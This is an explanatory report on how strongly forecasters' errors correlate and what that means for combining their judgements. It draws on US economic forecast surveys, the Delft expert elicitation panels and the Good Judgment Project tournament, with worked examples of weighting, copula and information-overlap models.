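The correlation rises steeply over the first few quarters. Zarnowitz suggests that forecasts for the near future contain more independent information. Much of what will determine this quarter's unemployment rate has already happened, and some forecasters have read the latest monthly figures while others have not. Nobody has data on events a year away, and the errors come mostly from things that surprise everyone. (Zarnowitz attributes the slight fall at four quarters to gaps in the surveys.)

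The growth figures are close to those of Diebold and colleagues. The inflation figures are much higher, at 0.71 to 0.83 against 0.58 to 0.65, and the gap between growth and inflation disappears. The more likely reason is that two jumps in oil prices surprised forecasters together in the 1970s, while the longer record includes decades of low and steady inflation. Any difficulty in modeling inflation would not explain the difference, since inflation was no easier to model in the 1970s. Error correlations therefore depend on the period as well as the group of experts. Someone who estimated ρ for inflation in calm years would have overestimated the panel's value in the next turbulent ones.

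### How often the average beats its members

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts gives a small advantage that can easily be missed in a short record. Batchelor and Dua (1995), in *Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts*, noted that averaging lowers the expected error variance, but actual results vary considerably around that expectation. They proposed measuring the benefit as the probability that combining forecasts reduces the error variance. Using this measure on a panel of US economists, they examined how the benefit changes with the number of forecasts and the variety of theories and techniques behind them.

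Zarnowitz's data show roughly how large such a probability can be. The group's average did better than 67% to 80% of individuals, depending on the variable, over the surveys each individual answered.

The average forecast beats individual forecasters less often on a single question. Reia and Fontanari examined almost 10,000 sets of forecasts from the survey, covering several indicators. The average was closer to the truth than every forecaster in under 2% of the sets, and closer than most forecasters in under 70%. They conclude that the crowd's advantage is too modest to justify its reputation. When they simulated unbiased forecasters with independent errors, the average beat most of them almost every time.

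High error correlation explains the difference. If a panel's average is 4 points too high and its members differ by only about 2 points, almost all the members below the average, or about half the panel, are closer to the truth than the average is. The average still has a lower expected squared error than a member picked at random, because the members above it are even further off.

### Four econometric models and the failure of fitted weights

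Clemen and Winkler found even higher correlations among four organisations that forecast US output with large econometric models: Wharton Econometrics, Chase Econometrics, Data Resources and the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis. They calculated 48 pairwise error correlations for growth in real and nominal output between 1971 and 1982, at horizons of one to four quarters. The correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 and averaged 0.90. At that average, the four models together are equivalent to 1.08 independent ones.

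In theory, these correlations can be used to calculate the weights that minimise a combined forecast's expected squared error. Clemen and Winkler tried this, re-estimating the weights each quarter from the previous twenty quarters. The simple average had a mean squared error 17.6% lower than the fitted weights, averaged over the eight combinations of variable and horizon. Even using only the model with the largest error in the previous quarter gave a mean squared error 10.6% lower than the fitted weights did.

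The formula fails because, when correlations are high, small changes in them greatly alter the weights. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and another's 1.1. If the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the better forecaster's weight only rises from 0.56 to 0.57. But at a correlation of 0.85 the weight is 0.81, at 0.90 it is 0.96, and at 0.95 it is 1.38. The weaker forecaster's weight at 0.95 is then −0.38, so if the better one predicts growth of 3% and the weaker one 8%, the combined forecast is about 1.1%, lower than either. With twenty observations, the standard error of a correlation near 0.9 is about 0.04, so chance alone can turn a reasonable weight into a negative one.

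Shorter records make this much worse. With five quarters of data, Clemen and Winkler got a combined growth forecast of −9.0%, almost all of it from two models. Wharton's forecast, the highest of the four, had a large negative weight, and Data Resources' forecast, the lowest, had a large positive one, so the gap between them pulled the combined forecast far below both. The simple average of the four was 6.7%, almost exactly the actual growth rate.

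Forcing the combined forecast to stay within the range of the four inputs reduced the mean squared error by only 6.9%. Setting all the correlations to zero reduced it by 17.4%, almost as much as simple averaging did. The assumption of zero correlation was plainly false, but it helped because it kept every weight positive and, since the four models were similarly accurate, close to a quarter. Clemen summarises a simulation by Bunn and Topping (1984), which found that assuming independence improves forecasts when there are fewer than 30 observations, the correlations are positive and the variances are roughly equal.

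Estimation error is only part of the explanation. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, showed that when forecasts share a large common shock, even perfect weights improve the combined forecast only slightly. The shock enters every forecast in full and the weights add up to one, so it also enters every weighted average in full, and weights can reduce only the rest of the error. The best weights do not depend on the size of the shock, so they can be clearly unequal and still offer almost no improvement.

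Elliott showed this with three simulated forecasters whose private errors had variances of 1, 5 and 5, so that the best weights were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When the common shock had a standard deviation of 1, the simple average had a mean squared error 26% higher than a combination with weights estimated from past errors. The gap was 7.6% at a standard deviation of 2 and 1.9% at 3. At 4 and above, the simple average was slightly better, because estimating the weights added more error than the better weighting removed.

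Estimated weights have sometimes beaten the simple average. Clemen reports that Figlewski (1983) got a substantial improvement by combining economists' forecasts of consumer prices with a "single-index" model, which restricts the correlations much as the market model in finance does for share prices. In such a model, each forecaster has some sensitivity to one common factor and a private error. For forty forecasters, this means estimating about 80 numbers, compared with 820 for an unrestricted covariance matrix.

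Clemen and Guerard (1989) asked whether anyone needs more than one econometric forecast. They compared forecasts of US output with a naive extrapolation of past growth. According to Clemen's summary, one econometric forecast was worth obtaining for the current quarter, but econometric forecasts added little for later quarters, and obtaining a second one did not appear worthwhile.

### Money supply, company earnings and the euro area

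Figlewski and Urich (1983) combined forecasts of the US money supply, which traders in government debt watched closely at the time. Clemen and Winkler cite their data as another case of high pairwise error correlations. In Clemen's account, the simple average again performed well, and the results suggested that trading Treasury bills and futures on the combined forecast could have been profitable. If so, the combined forecast contained information that market prices did not yet reflect, even though the forecasters' errors were highly correlated.

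Clemen also gives correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 for three judgemental forecasters of the balance of payments, from a study by Fildes and Fitzgerald (1983), but does not say whether the correlations are between the forecasts or their errors. The study found that adding statistical time-series models to the three forecasters reduced the error. Adding another similar expert probably would not have.

For company earnings, Driver, Trapani and Urga (2013), in *On the Use of Cross-Sectional Measures of Forecast Uncertainty*, list several studies that found analysts' forecasts to be correlated. The standard measure of how far their errors are correlated is one that Barron and colleagues published in 1998. It requires only the number of analysts N, the variance D of their forecasts around the mean forecast, and the expected squared error SE of that mean:

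ρ = (SE − D/N) / (SE − D/N + D)

The formula follows from the equal-correlation model. D estimates the private error variance, and the mean forecast's squared error is the common variance plus D/N. If ten analysts' forecasts have a variance of 4 and their mean has a mean squared error of 6.4, the common variance is 6.4 − 4/10 = 6, and ρ is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6.

This is convenient because it does not require tracking any analyst over time, but it is unreliable for one company in one quarter, when SE is a single squared error. If the mean forecast of those ten analysts is exactly right, the formula gives ρ = −0.11. If it is off by 10 cents a share, with D still 4 in squared cents, the formula gives 0.96, even though the analysts may have worked the same way in both quarters. The measure is informative only when SE and D are averaged over many companies or quarters.

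The European Central Bank runs its own survey of professional forecasters. Genre and colleagues (2013) used that survey, and Diebold and colleagues cite them as part of the evidence that simple averages perform surprisingly well. Diebold and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis on the European data, but warn that the two surveys differ in period, definitions and timing, so a difference in ρ would not necessarily mean that European economists think more or less alike.

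### Missed recessions and common shocks

Economists' best-known shared failure is missing recessions. An, Jalles and Loungani, in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), compared growth forecasts with outcomes in many countries. Forecasters generally recognised that a recession year would differ from other years, but they misjudged the size of the downturn by a wide margin until the year was almost over. Private and official forecasts were virtually identical, so consulting both did not help.

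When all forecasters miss in the same direction, it is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it seems. Elliott notes that this happens often, and that an unforeseeable shock alone can cause it even if the forecasts are evenly spread around the best possible one. If errors are normal with a correlation of ρ = 0.8, all forty members of a panel will fall on the same side of the outcome about 29% of the time. With independent errors, this would almost never happen.

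Growth forecasts are also averages over possible outcomes. Suppose an economy grows by 2.5% in a normal year and shrinks by 2% in a recession. A forecaster who correctly sees a 30% chance of recession should forecast growth of about 1.2%, and should forecast a contraction only if the chance of recession exceeds 56%. A panel of such forecasters would miss most recessions even if every member judged the chances correctly.

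A single shock can raise ρ noticeably, as the pandemic did. US output fell at an annual rate of roughly 30% in the second quarter of 2020, when forecasters surveyed early that year had expected ordinary growth. An error of about 30 points, squared and spread over the 219 quarters that Diebold and colleagues studied, adds about 4 to the average squared error for next-quarter growth, more than a fifth of the total of 18.6. Without that quarter, ρ would be about 0.74 instead of 0.80. For forecasts made a year ahead, the rebound in the third quarter was an equally large surprise, and leaving out both quarters lowers ρ from 0.83 to about 0.74. The correlation would still be high, and data from the 1970s give similar figures.

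Smaller shocks probably explain much of the rest. Diebold and colleagues find that the survey has effectively no ability to predict growth by three quarters ahead, and they cite work showing that simple extrapolation is hard to beat even at short horizons. If neither the panel nor researchers working with hindsight can find a method that does much better, forecasters probably couldn't have foreseen most of the common error with the information they had.

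Zarnowitz's individual records support the same conclusion, though less firmly. If the common error came entirely from shocks and ρ were 0.8, about one forecaster in eight would beat the group's average over 23 surveys by luck, as would about one in five of those with half the usual private error. The actual share was 20% to 33%, so some forecasters may really have seen what others missed. Zarnowitz also found that people who ranked well on one variable tended to rank well on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.36, but smaller private errors could also produce this. These records cannot reveal a misjudgement that all 79 forecasters shared, because nobody would have beaten the average by avoiding it.

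The stronger evidence of shared misjudgement is how late forecasters revise their forecasts. They can't be blamed for failing to foresee a financial crisis two years ahead, but by the autumn of a recession year most of the damage has been done. Forecasters whose numbers are still far too high by then have been slow to respond to available news. Some of the delay is excusable, since statisticians publish output figures months late and then revise them, but some probably reflects reluctance to be the first to announce a recession.

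The record does not show exactly how much of the common error comes from shocks. For growth forecasts a year ahead, where ρ = 0.83, the correlation in the remaining errors would be 0.15 if shocks made up 80% of the error variance and 0.43 if they made up 70%. Any estimate of how independently economists read the available evidence therefore depends almost entirely on which share is closer to the truth.

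## Structured expert elicitation panels

Structured expert elicitation more often concerns things that already exist but are hard to measure, such as how toxic a substance is to humans, whereas much of what economists get wrong depends on future events. An analyst asks a panel of specialists to state their uncertainty in a fixed format, then combines the answers by a rule chosen in advance. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes 45 such panels run by the Delft University of Technology, with 521 experts in fields from nuclear safety and volcanoes to banking. Of the groups whose errors have been measured, these panels are the most similar to specialists judging an unfamiliar risk, because analysts use them when relevant theory and data exist but the quantity of interest can't be measured directly.

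### Quantiles and seed questions

Each expert usually gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each quantity. An expert who answers 2, 10 and 40 believes there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 2, an even chance that it is below 10 and a 5% chance that it is above 40. The experts also answer seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. A panel on human toxicity, for example, could answer seed questions about animal experiments. General-knowledge questions are a poor substitute, because performance on them did not predict performance in an expert's own field in studies that Cooke and Goossens cite.

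The classical model, the usual method of analysing these panels, gives each expert a calibration score. It counts how many true values fell into each of the four ranges marked off by the expert's quantiles, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of them. If the actual shares over N questions are s₁ to s₄ and the expected shares are p₁ to p₄, the score depends on:

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

For a perfectly calibrated expert, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the calibration score is the probability of a value at least as large as the one observed. An expert whose four ranges contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of ten true values scores 0.68. An expert with counts of 3, 3, 2 and 2, whose 90% ranges missed the true value half the time, scores 0.014.

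An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and experts below a cutoff get no weight. The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The weights don't account for error correlation, so if two members always gave identical answers, the average would include the same opinion twice.

Seed questions are scarce because answering them takes experts' time. *Decoupled Copula Models* (Save, 2025) notes that panels often have fewer than 15, enough to compare the experts' calibration roughly but very few for estimating correlations.

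### How strongly the experts' errors correlate

Cooke made the broadest measurement, using 40 panels with at least ten experts and ten seed questions each. To compare questions in different units, Cooke recorded the percentile of each expert's distribution at which the true value fell. For the expert who answered 2, 10 and 40, a true value of 10 is at the 50th percentile and one of 40 is at the 95th. The average correlation between experts' percentiles was 0.39. Differences between questions explained 40% of the variance in the percentiles, while differences between experts explained only 8%.

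Percentiles compress large errors, so 0.39 is slightly lower than the ordinary error correlation. For well-calibrated experts with normal errors, the ordinary correlation would be about 0.41. If the experts were so overconfident that nearly every true value fell at an extreme of their distributions, the percentiles would indicate little more than the sign of each error, and the sign conversion would give 0.57. Overconfidence is common in these panels, so the typical figure is probably between 0.41 and 0.57.

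Kallen and Cooke give average sign correlations for the panel of eight atmospheric dispersion experts and for a panel of five investment managers who forecast office rents in Dutch cities. The table shows all three results converted to the ordinary scale, along with what the equal-correlation formula gives for each.

| Source | Published correlation | Approximate error correlation | Experts per panel | Effective number |
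|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke, 40 panels | 0.39 (percentiles) | 0.41 to 0.57 | 17 on average | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Kallen and Cooke, atmospheric dispersion | 0.55 (signs) | 0.76 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Kallen and Cooke, office rents | 0.32 (signs) | 0.48 | 5 | 1.7 |

The dispersion panel is probably atypical. Kallen and Cooke used it as an illustration and noted that it has the features their dependence model requires, since every pair of experts is positively correlated. The average over 40 panels is a better guide to an unfamiliar panel.

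This correlation is well below the 0.8 found for US growth forecasts, probably because seed questions often concern existing facts, so their answers are less subject to the common shocks that future events produce. Some common shock remains because the result of a single experiment depends partly on chance. Experts who all correctly predict the average result will all miss an unusual one by about the same amount.

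All of these correlations leave out shared bias, and the sign correlation also excludes any expert who always errs on the same side, because that expert's score never varies. This can easily happen in a short record. An expert with an 80% chance of guessing too low on each question has a 17% chance of guessing too low on all of eight. A panel whose members all guessed too low every time would share an obvious bias but have no measurable sign correlation.

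### Why short records make experts look independent

Kallen and Cooke's test rejected independence in 12 of 26 Delft panels. (Their conclusion mistakenly says that they rejected "dependence".) Nearly all 12 had many seed questions. Most panels may be dependent, with the test unable to detect it when there are few seed questions, or the panels with many questions may happen to come from fields in which experts think alike.

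The test probably misses much of the dependence among experts' errors when records are short. For each question, it classifies each expert as above or below the truth. It then compares how often each pattern occurred with how often it would occur if the experts erred independently. All eight dispersion experts were too low on 8 of their 23 questions. Given how often each of them was too low, independence would produce that pattern less than once, so the test easily rejects independence. But ten experts can produce 1,024 patterns. With only ten seed questions, most of the patterns that occur may appear just once whether the experts are independent or moderately correlated, which leaves the test little data to distinguish the two cases.

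In the office-rent panel, for example, the test gave a p-value of 0.69, no evidence of dependence, even though the average sign correlation was 0.32. If the five managers had been independent, the average of their ten pairwise correlations over 16 questions would have had a standard error of about 0.08, which puts 0.32 four standard errors above zero. A test that used only the average would easily have rejected independence. However, this calculation assumes that the 16 questions are unrelated, and rents in different Dutch cities probably rise and fall together, so the evidence against independence is weaker than four standard errors suggests.

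Related questions are also a problem for the long records. Five of the eleven panels with 19 or more seed questions concerned how pollutants disperse or settle. Similar measurements can produce the same pattern of errors repeatedly even if the experts are independent, and the test would then reject independence too often. Cooke's figure of 0.39 is less vulnerable because related questions make a correlation noisier but don't systematically raise it, and averaging over 40 panels removes most of the noise.

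### Agreement and accuracy

Cooke also examined whether panels whose experts err together perform worse. Panels whose members were more often on the same side of the truth tended to be worse calibrated but to have smaller percentage errors, though neither relationship was strong.

The result was clearer for the experts' 90% ranges. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to be the better calibrated members of well-calibrated panels, but the worse calibrated members of badly calibrated ones. Being close to the consensus is therefore a good sign in an expert only if the consensus is reliable, and establishing that takes seed questions. Cooke finds this unsurprising, but adds that people who treat scientific consensus as a mark of credibility were probably hoping for a different result.

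Experts were also much less alike in whether their ranges contained the true value than in where they placed their medians. A colleague's range may therefore make up for one that is too narrow, but the two experts' best estimates are more likely to be wrong in the same direction.

### Whether modelling dependence improves the answer

Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, argue that ignoring dependence between experts leads to overconfidence, as it does with any other data. This is certainly true of methods that multiply the experts' probability densities as if they were independent. If forty experts all state the same normal distribution, with a 90% range of 10 to 20, multiplying their densities narrows the range to between 14.2 and 15.8. The classical model averages the distributions instead, which leaves the range at 10 to 20 however many experts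 agree, so a correction for dependence has less overconfidence to remove.

Performance weighting can make dependence matter even less, because error correlation has no effect on the combined answer when only one expert contributes to it. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, point out that most experts receive zero weight in a large proportion of the classical model's applications, and that all the weight often goes to one person. This happened in the office-rent panel.

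Choosing what to average can matter far more than any correction for correlation. In 49 panels for which Cooke gives results, the simple average of the experts' medians had an average error of 1,472 times the true value, because a single enormous estimate can dominate it. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result cut the average error to 3.8 times the true value. Weighting them by the experts' performance instead cut it to 2.2 times.

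Kallen and Cooke tried a method that Jouini and Clemen had proposed in 1996. It multiplies the experts' densities and corrects for dependence with a copula, a function that describes how variables move together separately from how each one is distributed. In the dispersion panel its calibration score was 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for equal weights and 0.36 for performance weights. In the office-rent panel it scored 0.02, against 0.12 and 0.33. (The performance weights had an advantage, since they came from the same questions used for scoring. The equal weights did not.)

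Multiplication causes part of the trouble because it gives zero probability to any value that even one expert rules out. But the correction for dependence can also make the results worse. Save later tested a version of the method on 47 panels and found that the average gap between stated and observed probabilities was 7.9 percentage points with the copula and 4.7 when the densities were multiplied as if the experts were independent.

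Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, reached a more favourable conclusion after analysing every study then in the Delft database. Wilson distinguished correlation between experts from correlation within an expert, which arises when the same person makes similar errors on different questions. Correlation between experts was more common, and modelling it improved forecasts in the studies where it occurred.

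A benefit in the studies where Wilson found correlations doesn't imply a benefit for a panel with eight seed questions. If correlations are easiest to detect in long records, as Kallen and Cooke's results suggest, those studies probably had more questions from which to estimate the correlations.

Hartley and French's model groups experts who gave similar answers to the seed questions instead of estimating correlations. They reason that shared knowledge strong enough to matter should be visible in those answers. Experts in a group share a distribution, and the groups share an overall one, so ten experts in one group count for less than ten spread across several groups. The model also widens the ranges of experts who were overconfident on the seed questions. If an expert's correction factor is 2 and their median is 10, a lower quantile of 8 becomes 6.

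On the Delft data, this model gave medians similar to those of the classical model but wider ranges, and it was better calibrated and less informative. It isn't clear how much of this came from the grouping, because the model also widens overconfident experts' ranges, which would improve calibration by itself. Hartley and French leave a comparison with and without that step to future research. Grouping experts by similar answers may also reduce the influence of the best ones. Two excellent experts will both be close to the truth, and therefore to each other, so the model may group them together even if their small remaining errors are independent.

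### Weak dependence or too few questions

Save's 47 panels had 446 experts and 548 seed questions in total. The model first corrects each expert's habitual errors, such as estimates that are usually too high or ranges that are too narrow, and can then include dependence between the experts. Save left out each question in turn, fitted the model to the panel's other questions and checked its prediction for the missing one.

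The chosen version had an average gap of 1.8 percentage points between stated and observed probabilities, compared with 2.8 for equal weights and 3.2 for the classical model. Save selected that version using the same panels, so the advantage may be smaller on new ones. Versions with and without dependence performed about equally well, and Save concluded that the improvement came from correcting bias. Save suggests that dependence may make little difference to predictions, or that the available methods and data may be unable to capture it.

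The average panel had nine or ten experts and about twelve questions, which left eleven for fitting when one was held out. Ten experts form 45 pairs, and a correlation estimated from eleven questions has a standard error of about 0.25. Models flexible enough to treat each pair differently are therefore likely to fit noise rather than real dependence. Save's most flexible type, a vine copula, predicted the held-out question worse than assuming independence did in 49% of cases and better in 35%.

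To prevent this, the version that Save compared with other methods links experts only when the rank correlation between their errors, Kendall's tau, is at least 0.7, which for normal errors is an ordinary correlation of about 0.89. Most pairs in a panel with Cooke's average correlation would fall far short of this and be treated as independent, so the comparison could not show the benefit of modelling moderate dependence. In 37% of Save's tests of this type of copula, the result was exactly the same as under independence, presumably because no pair qualified. In the other tests, the copula gave a better prediction than independence 61% of the time.

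The links are some evidence of real dependence. In panels of ten independent experts answering ten questions, a link that strong would occur by chance in at most about one panel in ten, though more often with fewer questions.

Save also tried a Frank copula, which describes the dependence of the whole panel with a single number. Eleven questions should be enough to estimate one number roughly, yet this model did worse than independence on 56% of the missing questions, so a shortage of questions does not explain everything. If ten experts had normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.4, a model using that correlation would beat independence on about three questions in four. The Frank copula may have the wrong shape for these errors, or the fitted dependence may often have been too strong, since Save got better results after capping it. On 92 of the 548 questions, however, the Frank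 copula assigned the actual result more than five times the likelihood that independence did.

Correcting bias also removes part of the error that experts share. The dispersion experts tended to guess low, so raising all their estimates would correct a mistake that most of them made. The benefit that Save attributes to bias correction may come partly from removing this shared error, and is not evidence that the original judgements were independent.

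On balance, Save's result is better evidence of too few questions and unsuitable models than of weak dependence. More seed questions would help by making the correlations easier to estimate. Van Rooij (2005), in *Performance of Expert Judgement Methods with Expert Modelling*, recommends adding seed questions whenever an analyst suspects that experts are highly correlated, though partly for a mistaken reason. In van Rooij's simulations, an expert's calibration score fell as the correlation among that expert's own errors rose, because related answers amount to fewer independent ones. Van Rooij extends this to correlation between experts, which the simulations did not include. But each expert's calibration score uses only that expert's answers, so it does not depend on whether other experts make the same errors.

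An analyst who can't add questions can still get some information about the average correlation from a short record. With ten experts and ten questions, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.13 if the true value is 0.4. Save's more successful copulas pulled the estimated correlations towards zero, but Cooke's results suggest that 0.4 or slightly higher would be a better target, much as Clemen and Winkler used 0.7 for their econometric models. None of these studies tested this on the Delft panels.

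Save also suggests trying several dependence structures to see how much the answer changes. For ten equally accurate experts, the effective number of independent experts is 3.6 at a correlation of 0.2, 2.2 at 0.4 and 1.6 at 0.57, compared with 10 if they are treated as independent.

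## Forecasting tournaments

Expert panels rarely answer enough questions to measure their error correlation well. Forecasting tournaments have hundreds of questions and thousands of forecasters. The best-studied data come from the Good Judgment Project, one of several research groups that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), each group built its own platform and gave its own forecasters the same questions as the other groups, about outcomes a few weeks to several months away.

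### The Good Judgment Project

One question, posed in September 2011, was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year. Others concerned the Syrian civil war, Arctic sea ice and the gap between German and Spanish bond yields. IARPA varied the topics to measure general forecasting skill with as little help as possible from specialist knowledge, so the results are less directly relevant to a panel of specialists than those from the Delft panels.

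Forecasters stated a probability for each event and could update it as often as they liked while the question was open. They knew that the project would judge them by their Brier scores. They received $150 for meeting a minimum level of participation, however accurate they were, and leaderboards displayed the best 20 scores. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a sense of the scale. Someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time would have been roughly in the middle of the pack, with a score of 0.16. (AI Impacts gives this as 0.32, because the project used a version of the Brier score that is twice as large.)

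The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive probability training or no training. The training covered base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. Team members could see and debate each other's forecasts, but each person submitted their own. At the end of each year, the project named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together for the next year.

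### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used these data to study why some groups forecast better than others. They illustrate their model with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters state the probability of two heads. Someone who has seen neither toss should say 25%. Someone who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary with the outcome, so their variation is information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased and says 36% before seeing either toss.

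Noise arises when a forecaster sees the first toss and an unrelated one, and mistakes the unrelated one for the second. This forecaster says 100% after seeing two heads and 0% otherwise. The forecasts have a variance of 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is 0.0625. In the model, this covariance is information and the remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

If two such forecasters see the same first toss but different unrelated ones, their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5. If they also see the same unrelated toss, their forecasts are identical and ρ is 1. Averaging does not remove the noise from the unrelated toss in this case, because both forecasts contain it.

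For real events, the model works in four steps:

1. Each event has a hidden score with a variance of 1, which represents everything relevant to the outcome. The event happens if the score is above zero.
2. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of that score. Bias is the difference between the average reading and the average score. Information is the covariance between the reading and the score, from 0 for none to 1 for complete knowledge. Noise is the rest of the reading's variance.
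3. The forecaster turns the reading into a probability, Φ(reading / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew about them they would correct for them, and the data could not separate the three components.
4. Any two forecasters in a group have readings with the same covariance. This is the model's parameter for dependence.

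The dependence parameter can reflect either shared noise or shared information and does not separate the two, according to the software documentation on CRAN, the main archive for the R programming language. Satopää and colleagues estimated it only to complete the model, and their main results concern the other three parameters.

The analysis covered yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and used the forecasts in force 30 days before the outcome was known. Every question was coded so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time.

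| Group | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Trained, alone | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Untrained, in teams | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Trained, in teams | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The rows come from separate comparisons on sets of 87 to 191 questions, so small differences between them mean little. (On the questions used to compare them with superforecasters, untrained people working alone scored 0.19.)

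Training meant to reduce bias mostly reduced noise among people working alone. The estimated probability that it reduced their noise was almost 1, while the probability that it increased their information was only 0.52. Teamwork reduced bias and noise and increased information. Superforecasters were also better on all three, although the evidence that they were less biased than trained teams was weaker, with a probability of 0.73. Lower noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals.

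The bias is large for everyone except superforecasters. The fitted parameters imply that untrained people gave changes from the status quo an average probability of about 38%, twice the rate at which changes happened.

The model's parameters imply Brier scores of about 0.24 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, both clearly worse than the actual scores. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the model to AI forecasts and finds a smaller gap between modelled and observed improvements. The ranking of the groups is more reliable than the exact size of each component.

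### Error correlation derived from crowd size

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that averaging the probabilities of untrained people working alone reduced the expected Brier score by about 0.05, again 30 days before the outcome. ρ can be derived from this effect. Lower noise improved the score by 0.07, but the average was also more biased and less informative than a typical individual's forecast, which worsened it by 0.02.

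A typical question had about 75 of these forecasters. With an individual score of 0.21, the average scores 0.16, so R = 0.16/0.21 = 0.762. Inverting the crowd-size curve gives:

ρ = (75 × 0.762 − 1)/74 = 0.76

The correlation of 0.76 is an approximate, derived figure, not a published one. The 0.05 is a rounded difference between modelled scores, and comparing it with the modelled individual score of 0.24 instead of the actual 0.21 would give ρ = 0.79. At ρ = 0.76, forty forecasters are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, about the same as for economists' growth forecasts.

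Much of this correlation comes from common shocks, and the superforecasters' scores set an upper limit on the shocks' share. On the questions both groups answered, superforecasters scored 0.08 and untrained individuals 0.19, so shocks made up at most 0.08/0.19, or 42%, of the untrained forecasters' squared error. Removing the shocks leaves a correlation of at least (0.76 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or about 0.6.

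Part of that 0.6 comes from the tendency to overestimate change, which by the model's estimates accounts for about a sixth of the untrained forecasters' squared error. Removing that as well leaves a correlation of about 0.4, close to the lower end of the range for the Delft panels, where much less of the error comes from future events.

These steps are rough because they combine figures from different sets of questions. They also count outdated forecasts as misjudgement. The project carried each person's latest forecast forward until they changed it, so some untrained forecasters may have shared an error only because none of them had looked at the question for weeks.

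Based on the model's parameters, these forecasters appear to have shared noise as well as information. The derived ρ is 0.76 to 0.79. It would have been about 0.67 if they had shared all their information but none of their noise. If they had overlapped as little as the model allows, it would still have been about 0.60, because none of them knew the outcome. This evidence is weak because the modelled scores are far from the actual ones, but it is consistent with the idea that the same misleading news stories affect many people.

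### When experts see different evidence

The equal-correlation model treats disagreement between experts as error, but experts can also disagree because they know different things. Averaging their probabilities then wastes some of their knowledge. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) give a simple example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, tosses it and gets heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3.

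If two forecasters both say 2/3 after seeing the same coin toss, the best combined answer is also 2/3. If each saw a different toss of the same coin, it has landed heads twice, and the best answer is 4/5. Which case applies cannot be determined from the forecasts alone. The average is 2/3 in both cases, so it is too close to 50% in the second.

The general model treats the evidence about an event as a large pool of small pieces, some pointing towards the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each expert sees a share d of the pool and states the correct probability given that share. Any two experts have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. The model has no noise or bias, so experts differ only because they have seen different pieces.

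For n experts who are alike in these respects, the best combined forecast requires three steps. First, convert each probability to a probit, which is the point on a standard normal distribution with that much probability below it, and average the probits. The probit of 50% is 0 and that of 70% is 0.524. Second, calculate:

m = n / [1 + (n−1)λ]

This has the same form as the effective number of experts, with overlap in the place of error correlation. Third, multiply the average probit by the following factor and convert the result back to a probability:

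m√(1 − d) / √(1 − dm)

Suppose five experts have each seen a tenth of the evidence, and their forecasts average 70% on the probit scale, a probit of 0.524. If the overlap is low, at λ = 0.2, then m = 5/1.8 = 2.78. The average probit is then multiplied by a factor of 2.78 × 0.949/0.850 = 3.10, which gives 1.63, or a combined forecast of 95%. If the overlap is high, at λ = 0.8, then m = 1.19, the factor is 1.20, and the combined forecast is 74%. With complete overlap, the factor is 1 and the forecast stays at 70%.

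| Overlap λ | m | Factor | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 3.10 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

A decision maker who mistook high overlap for low overlap would be 95% sure of something that deserved only 74%.

Experts' errors can be highly correlated even when their evidence overlaps little. Each of these experts has missed nine tenths of the evidence, and they have mostly missed the same evidence. On the model's hidden scale, their errors have a correlation of (1 − 2d + λd)/(1 − d), where d is the share of the evidence each expert has seen and λ is the overlap. The correlation is 0.91 when the overlap is 0.2 and 0.98 when it is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.91, the effective number of experts is 1.08 rather than five, yet after the adjustment their combined forecast reflects 2.78 times as much information as one expert's.

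The effective number measures how much a plain average improves on one expert, while m measures how much more the experts know together than one of them does. Experts' errors on questions about the future can therefore be highly correlated even when each expert has learned something different. But using that knowledge requires more than an average, and whoever combines the forecasts has to know or estimate how much the experts' knowledge overlaps.

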